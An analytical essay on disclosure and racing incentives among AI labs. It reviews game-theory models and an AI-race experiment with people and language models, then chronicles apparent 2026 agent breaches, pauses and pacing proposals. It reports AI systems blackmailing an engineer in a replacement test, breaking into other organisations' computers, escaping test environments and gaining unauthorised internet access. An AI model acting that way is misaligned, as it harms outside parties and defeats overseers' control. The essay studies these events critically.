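The argument changes when the audience is a rival instead of a customer. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down would publish its most alarming results, so they would take its silence as a sign that it had found little to worry about.

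### Making capabilities public

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of that model but add luck. Two states each have a capability between 0 and µ, and each gives up some of it for safety. The state with the higher score is now only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, m:

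first state's odds of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × its lead in score)).

With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88% chance if m is 20. If m is infinite, the higher score always wins, as in the original model.

Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects, which are easiest to see when m is infinite. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for pairs of labs when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

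| Capabilities of the two labs | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |

When developers' capabilities are private, the leader takes the same precautions however close its rival is. When they are public, the leader drops nearly all of its precautions if its rival is close behind, but takes more care if its lead is large.

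Luck weakens the first effect because lowering safety no longer guarantees a win. If two labs know that they are equal, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, that level is 0.1 when m is 20 and 0.4 when m is 5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that making capabilities public raises the risk in decisive races and lowers it in less decisive ones. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity = 0.9, the effect reverses at m = 6. They expect early research to be less decisive than the final stages, which suggests that labs should be open at first and more secretive near the end.

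There is reason to doubt the switch, because the 2023 version's formula for private capabilities seems to apply luck to the capabilities themselves, while the calculation for public capabilities applies it to the labs' scores after they have cut safety. Weak labs cut more safety than strong ones, so the labs' scores are closer together than their capabilities, and luck should matter more than it does in the formula. With an m of 5, a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 1, the formula gives about a 45% chance of disaster, almost the same as when capabilities are public. A rough numerical solution of the same game, made for this comparison, gives about 34%, so private knowledge still looks safer at a level of decisiveness where the published formula makes the two about equally safe.

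The paper's historical cases show that disclosing progress can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of that race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed real Soviet progress to an American government that had underestimated it, and President Eisenhower responded by giving his own delayed satellite programme a higher priority.

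Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's system can cause a disaster, as a failed prototype might. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Safety levels can fall by half if the states know nothing about their capabilities, enmity is 1, and both systems matter equally.

### When a lab solves part of the problem

A lab that makes a breakthrough halfway through a project has to decide whether to announce it. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms that must solve one stage of a project before starting the next. Nobody knows whether the first stage is solvable. A firm that solves it can either announce the solution, which earns a reward but lets its rival use the solution too, or keep the solution secret and start the second stage alone.

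In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms announce early solutions and hide later ones. If enough time passes without either firm solving the problem, both quit. A firm that succeeds shortly before that point keeps quiet because its rival is about to leave, and an announcement would keep the rival in the race by proving that the problem can be solved.

During the early period, a rival's silence makes a firm more pessimistic about whether the problem is solvable. Suppose the firms start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is, and that if so, each has a 63% chance of solving it within a year. After a year without success, a firm that knew nothing about its rival would put the chance that the problem is solvable at 27%. A firm that has heard nothing from its rival, and knows the rival would have announced a solution, puts it at 12%.

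When an AI lab announces progress, a rival may conclude that it is behind, but also that its own research is worth funding. Song and Zhao mention other work in which firms disclose results to signal strength or scare off cautious competitors. That tactic should work less well on a rival confident of its own approach, which may take the announcement as good news about the technology and still expect to win.

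### When a lab finds a flaw

Suppose two labs are developing the same kind of system and one discovers that the system can't work safely. If that lab tells its rival, it may save the rival from a serious mistake. In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) study what happens when firms sometimes share such discoveries and sometimes hide them.

In one model, several firms consider investing in a project that is either good or bad. Only the first to invest can profit, and only if the project is good. While waiting, a firm may find proof that the project is bad, but never proof that it is good. A firm that has found no such proof grows more confident over time that the project is good.

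Hidden failures make a rival's silence hard to interpret. Suppose the project started with a 50% chance of being good and, if it were bad, each firm would have had a 50% chance of finding a flaw by now. A firm that has found nothing puts the chance that the project is good at 67%. If its rival always reports flaws and has reported none, that rises to 80%. If the rival never reports flaws, its silence is not evidence either way, and the rival's delay in investing may be a bad sign, because its researchers may have found a flaw and quietly given up.

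When the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, more disclosure doesn't prevent mistakes, because the firms learn faster but use the extra confidence to invest sooner. If half of all projects are good and investing costs 70% of what a success earns, the model implies that out of 100 projects, firms invest in all 50 good ones and about 21 of the 50 bad ones, whether they disclose everything or nothing. Anyone who loses more from a failure than the firms do would rather the firms kept their failures private, because the firms would then make the same mistakes later.

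When firms differ in openness, the one that discloses less has an advantage, because it learns from its rival's failures while revealing little about its own. Requiring every firm to disclose more can reduce the total benefit when competition is severe, but it does more good if the firm that comes second also earns something. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore suggest making the contest less winner-take-all before promoting transparency.

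In this model, a failure hurts only the firm that invested. A lab that also expects to suffer from its rival's disaster has one more reason than these firms do to report a flaw. But it would still give up an advantage if the rival didn't do the same.

Labs may also hide what they are doing with what they have learned. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, considers two players who can't see each other's findings or tell whether the other has already acted. Each wants to move first but also to make the right decision. Bai argues that hidden actions make players more eager to move first, so they gather less information. In some cases, they may decide at once without investigating, even if investigating is free, because the other player could move first while they investigate.

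### Can a rival's warning be believed?

The firms in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model can hide a flaw, but they can't invent one. If they could, they would always claim the project was bad to discourage their rivals, and nobody would learn anything from the claim.

AI developers who warn about danger face the suspicion that they only want to slow their rivals down. The leader keeps its lead if everyone else slows down, and a lab that is behind has time to catch up if the leader does. When two labs each believe they are ahead, each can dismiss the other's warning as an attempt to gain time to catch up. Disagreement about who will win can therefore make it harder to agree about the danger, even when a warning is sincere.

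In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would favour it. The following month, LeCun made a similar charge after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign. He thought the company wanted rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download. In 2026, Karpf and Bueno de Mesquita also pointed to the companies' self-interest.

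In 2025, Amodei replied to Sacks's charge by pointing to California's new AI safety law, which Anthropic had supported. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens Anthropic more than start-ups. This answers the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small companies, but the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers that had done less safety work.

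A request for regulation doesn't reveal a lab's motive. A lab that would lose too much by slowing down alone would ask for a rule that binds everyone, and so would a lab that only wanted to protect its position.

A lab's warning is easier to believe if the lab would lose by faking it. Suppose a lab gains 10 if its rival slows down. It loses nothing by giving a warning, so it would give one whether or not it was worried. Now suppose it also pauses its own work and loses 15 by doing so. If it isn't worried, it loses 5 overall. If it expects its next model to cause accidents that would lose it 12, and the pause prevents them, it gains 7 overall. Only the worried lab would pause, so the rival can believe the warning.

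To convince rivals, a pause has to be visible and has to set the lab back. A lab waiting for new chips could stop training for a month and lose little. Shelving a finished product that customers want is more convincing, and so is giving outside evaluators access that the lab can't easily withdraw. The lab can also publish a test that rivals can run on their own models. They then don't need to trust the lab's motives, because they can see the result for themselves.

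Drug companies seem to respond to a rival's costly decisions. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that when a company dropped out of a race to develop a drug, competitors using similar technology became more likely to end their own projects, even though they had one fewer rival to beat. Abandoning a drug is expensive, so it is better evidence of a problem than a press release.

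### An AI race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players learned their rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. Because players always had this information, the experiment can show how people react to a rival whose behaviour they can see, but not how openness compares with secrecy.

The analysis covers 338 people recruited online. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they tied. A winner who had a setback lost everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

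The researchers registered two predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of people's appetite for risk to predict who would choose the unsafe option, but it didn't. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, didn't choose the unsafe option significantly more often either, once the analysis accounted for events during the race.

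The rules may help explain why the higher risk made so little difference. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tiny lead is enough to win the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose safely split the prize and earn 59 points each, including their payments for each round. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player has a 90% chance of keeping the whole prize and earns about 99 points on average.

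The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice. Players who started with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The analysis has two full versions, which differ in whether they account for a player's first move. Being behind was linked to more unsafe choices in both, but the link was statistically significant in only one. The link applied to players who, like their rival, had just chosen safely. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, it largely disappeared or slightly reversed.

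The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as cause and effect. Still, if people respond to unsafe behaviour by copying it, a simple policy of openness could backfire, because revealing that one lab has cut corners could lead others to do the same. Revealing that a lab is being careful might similarly spread caution.

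### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The table shows how often each group chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
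| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people's behaviour varied much more than that of most models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two, both of which began with safe choices by both players. This may be partly because the models played copies of themselves, so a cautious model always met a cautious opponent, while people faced a wider range of opponents.

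The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's last move best predicted the next move of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's. Two of the Gemini models responded most to the maximum risk, which had made little difference to people.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved as the falling-behind theory predicts. It chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. But when its instructions briefly described a company boss who liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose the unsafe option 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

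It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when they presented the game differently under the same rules. The results are exploratory, and we can't infer from them how a lab's managers would behave or whether a model is safe to use.

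### What developers publish

Developers voluntarily disclose information mainly through *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities, weaknesses and safety tests and are usually published with the model. Some include findings that a company might prefer to hide. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test where it was about to be replaced. Rivals could try similar tests on their own models.

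Companies have also delayed or skipped disclosures. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. Most customers probably never looked for the cards. This is another way for the theory that silence reveals bad news to fail, since customers who don't notice a missing card won't assume the worst about the model.

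OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more convincing method in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, but made fewer false claims than OpenAI's reasoning models, which answered more of the questions. A competitor has little reason to flatter a rival, so its praise is more credible than the rival's praise of itself. It has a reason to exaggerate faults, but the rival can check those. The exercise covered models that were already public, so neither company had to reveal how far ahead its unreleased work was.

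Governments now require some disclosure. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish their safety policies and report on new models when they release them. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Much of this information goes to officials, not competitors, so a regulator may learn that two labs have found the same problem while each lab still thinks no other lab has found it.

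A lab's public models can be months behind the ones it has built. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025, the company announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that the company wouldn't release a model that strong for many months. Rivals learned that such a result was possible, but they couldn't test the model or check how safe it was.

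California's law covers part of this gap by also requiring large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. Rivals don't automatically see those summaries, so each lab still has to judge the race largely from the other's released models and announcements, while knowing its own unreleased models in detail. If two labs are each six months ahead of their public products, each could compare its unreleased models with the other's published results and conclude that it is winning.

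## What developers did with shared evidence in 2026

A lab that can't see its rivals' unreleased models still has to decide what to do if a rival is careless or far ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI had both put such decisions into their safety policies by the summer of 2026. That summer, several companies disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers.

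### Promises that depend on rivals

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition depends on who each lab believes is ahead. Suppose two labs have the same policy, count three months as a significant lead, and both discover a serious danger. Both pause if each thinks it is four months ahead, though at least one must be wrong, and neither pauses if each thinks they are level. Labs that overrate their position are more likely to stop under this policy. A lab that is behind but expects to win doesn't meet the condition, because it has no lead today. A lab that would rather carry on can easily avoid pausing by concluding that its rivals are close.

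OpenAI's clause depends on the company's beliefs about danger. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't add much to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would then be small.

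That reasoning works better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help. But if a rival's system has a 10% chance of accidentally causing a disaster and OpenAI's has an independent 2% chance, the combined chance is 11.8%. OpenAI's system therefore adds 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 2 points it would add alone.

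In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that builds better AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes it as a call for the major labs to slow down or pause for a while. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic's offer to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Its author thinks Anthropic would never have to honor the offer, because at least one rival would always refuse.

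### A summer of incidents

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a breach by its Muse AI. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

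Developers got this evidence at different times. Google acknowledged the breaches only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, so for four months its rivals had one less reason to check their own tests. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, described how four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic hadn't disclosed these failures before. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

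A lab can interpret a rival's accident as a sign that the rival is careless or that everyone's systems are dangerous. Under Tan's formula, the first interpretation makes the lab more willing to rush to deploy first, and the second makes it slightly less willing. In the earlier example, a lab that thought both systems were 80% safe would rush only for a prize above 12.5. If the accident lowers its estimate for only the rival's system to 60%, it would rush even for a prize of zero. If the accident lowers its estimate for both systems to 60%, it would rush only for a prize above 16.7.

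Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, even though nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He pointed out that Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents.

The companies also share a commercial risk that could hurt them long before any catastrophe, so even a lab that doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction has reason to worry. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry.

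### A letter and two pauses

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate.

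The letter probably achieved some of that, because senior people at four rival companies could see each other's names under the same statement. But they only asked for tools to slow AI down, and none of them promised to use them, so a developer still couldn't tell whether a rival would stop.

In a personal comment on the letter, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Within weeks, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its own *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at the highest level of danger for cyberattacks.

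Anthropic suspended some security tests after its own incidents and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It published its account on 31 August, after OpenAI's announcement, but the public record doesn't show that either company copied the other.

These August pauses are weak evidence about the race, because a company whose test has just let an AI into a stranger's computer would stop and fix the test even if it had no competitors. The pauses count against a strong version of Tan's claim that warning shots alone won't slow developers, but they slowed only some of the work, and only for weeks.

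### Amodei's plan and the replies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

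Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators. He also said that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm this, not halting training.

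Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk also expressed support, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Neither man committed his company to a slower timetable, though Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was describing a company that holds back an unsafe model whatever its rivals do, not denying the danger. If every developer always did that, no agreement would be needed. The models described earlier show why some might not, since a company bears all the losses from its own delay but only part of the harm from a shared disaster.

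OpenAI stopped more work later in September, pausing training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also paused other evaluation of these models and their use with outside tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, news broke that it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is better evidence that OpenAI was worried.

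The next day, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States wouldn't slow down, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

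His refusal matters because the companies may need government help to slow down together. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would require government support. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither promised to slow down.

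### Delays and launches before the listing

Anthropic first disclosed its best-known delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, before Amodei wrote about it. NDTV reports that the company told investors it had delayed *pretraining* a new model for more than a month. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic said it wanted to better protect its intellectual property and the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft. It also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

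In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own but would carry out the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry did. The February policy set a similar condition, but Anthropic's lead no longer seems to matter.

Companies kept releasing models that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the same trend that worried Amodei. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and sold shares to the public ten days later, raising about $81 billion.

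### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces its paragraph on delaying pretraining. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

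He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. Each week of delay also gives up more progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

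The actual loss should be smaller, because Anthropic didn't stop everything. UA.News reports that smaller-scale internal research continued, and that Amodei expected it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Customers could also keep using the models Anthropic had already released. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safety work wasn't good enough by January.

Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes this as a way to let safety and security catch up with development. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, the company's safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse.

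Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following them, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before adopting major new training methods, it was checking whether they would make models harder to monitor. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post listed the transfers among several costly steps Anthropic was taking on top of the delay.

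Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12% of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover between half and three quarters.

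Amodei also wants laws on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. He would rather block models that pass dangerous thresholds without corresponding safety measures than limit computing power, but he didn't say where the thresholds should be. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He argued that companies shouldn't rely on self-regulation because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the plan gives officials great power and does nothing to ensure they use it well.

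Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible. Unlike the February clause, this promise doesn't depend on rivals, but only a much more pessimistic belief would trigger it. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he was wrong.

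### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman would apply them even to a system that behaved exactly as its makers intended, because people might still lose control of something far beyond their understanding.

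A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. The requirements for the lowest threshold would focus on whether people could monitor what a model was doing. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

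Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare because companies calculate them differently. OpenAI still promised to publish its own progress despite the commercial sensitivity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The figures would help outsiders check whether OpenAI was slowing down, but rivals could also use them to judge how fast they needed to go to keep up.

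OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. It stopped some of its work anyway, but it wanted shared standards before anyone went much further.

The two companies disagreed about who should enforce the rules. Amodei wanted Congress to give a government agency the power to block dangerous models. UA.News points out that OpenAI didn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. The company would have to decide when the condition applied, as with Amodei's promise to stop.

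Neither company announced that it was matching the other's measures. It isn't clear whether Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers changed their plans in the days that followed. Google's last known step before the essays was to release another model.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that they never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because false statements in a share prospectus carry legal risk. This might reassure a rival, but the rival would still know little about how long the delay was or what work continued during it.

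Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the main way to verify pacing. They would have the same kind of access as employees, check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trained its models. Regulators sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

By the end of November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators. Outside researchers at METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company had roughly doubled its pace, with AI probably a large part of the reason. A rival couldn't have worked this out from Anthropic's public models alone.

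According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully kept its promise. Both were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property. This makes a pause harder to verify, because an evaluator that can't see a secret training method may not recognise a training run that uses it. The evaluator also has to be free to tell rivals what it finds. Otherwise, competitors may keep assuming that a company is still racing even when the evaluator knows it has stopped.

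### Who stopped, and for how long

The table lists the main stops and what each company is known to have done. "None known" means the company hadn't publicly announced a comparable stop, though it may have slowed down privately.

| Developer | Evidence it faced | What it said | What it stopped | For how long | Did a rival follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | It needed stronger controls | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for some training; the largest run waited until 28 August | Anthropic also paused some work, after its own incidents |
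| Anthropic, August | Its models' breaches of three organisations | It would improve alignment and security | Some security tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| Meta, by September | A breach by its own model | An industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | It needed more safeguards | Training and some other work on its most capable models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Training would wait for better safeguards; no date for the release | None known |
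| Google, autumn | Its model's breaches of three companies | It saw early signs of recursive self-improvement | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| xAI, autumn | Other companies' incidents | Musk supported Amodei's call | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, November | The industry's incidents and faster progress | It wanted a higher standard of safety | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; releases would wait for better safeguards | OpenAI published proposals but announced no matching delay |

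### Other reasons to wait

The desire to win could explain some of this without any fear of catastrophe. In its prospectus, Anthropic gave the risk of theft as its reason for delaying pretraining, and a thief who copied the new model could wipe out the company's lead. A hypothetical lab might expect a six-week delay to lower its chance of winning by 5 percentage points and a theft to lower it by 20. The delay would improve its chance of winning overall if the security work made a theft more than 25 percentage points less likely. This calculation leaves out the chance of disaster, so a lab that dismissed that danger completely could reach the same decision.

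Concern about theft doesn't explain everything Anthropic did. Moving staff to alignment work and holding back models that people could misuse wouldn't do much to stop a thief. The company may have had legal reasons for both, since CBS News reported that it told investors people could sue it over harm caused by its models. But a company mainly worried about lawsuits would probably welcome a law that protected it from them. Amodei argued that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect companies from liability, which counts against the legal explanation, though he risked little by saying so.

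The stock market listing also makes the timing look suspicious. Fudan University noted that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown came days after it reportedly filed confidential plans to sell shares. The November essay came out 11 days after the sale, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that same day, according to WPXI. Investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so the rise doesn't show that they liked it. Tech Trenches adds that an index company included the shares in its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The listing may help explain why Amodei published when he did, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic put off the training.

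A company with a lead is also better placed to wait. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That wait was longer than the one he announced in November and began well before the summer's incidents became public. In the pacing model described earlier, too, the leading firm gains most from slowing down.

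The later delays fit the companies' commercial positions less well. thezvi thinks Anthropic had a poor third quarter compared with OpenAI, because customers disliked several of its models. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% that quarter, and it had $131 billion in hand, so it could easily afford to wait. It had decided on the delay by late October, during or just after this weaker period. OpenAI stopped training in September, while its Astra model was impressing customers. A policy like Anthropic's would depend on the company's own estimate of its lead, and neither company published one.

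### What the stops reveal about beliefs

The summer's evidence clearly changed what people said about danger. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of the two things that had convinced him, and OpenAI made its largest stop after another incident of its own. It is harder to tell how much either company raised its estimate of the chance of disaster, because neither published a figure before or after, and some of their actions would have made sense for security or business reasons alone.

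The companies also showed that they would stop some work without waiting for their rivals, but not that they would let a rival win. If American labs are usually a few months apart, a company with a typical lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. Even with Mythos, Amodei described giving up only part of a lead. Nobody has yet had to choose in public between continuing a dangerous project and losing the lead to a competitor that refused to stop.

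Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete pause leave it unclear whether he would support one that everyone joined. One reason, his fear of authoritarian states, depends on what rivals do, so it should disappear if they all stopped too. His belief in AI's benefits and in safe development would remain. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects that he wouldn't. If so, a rival's promise to stop would not be enough to make Anthropic stop. At Davos, Hassabis had said he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined in.

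The companies revealed least about their odds of winning. A confident leader might pause because it can spare the time, and a lab that expects to lose might pause because it has less to gain by rushing. Both would look like the same six-week delay from outside. Someone would have to ask each company privately for its estimate of its own odds, and ask again after the next incident, to find out whether the estimates add up to more than 100%. METR has already studied OpenAI's Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's internal data, so evaluators like it may be the first outsiders able to ask both companies.
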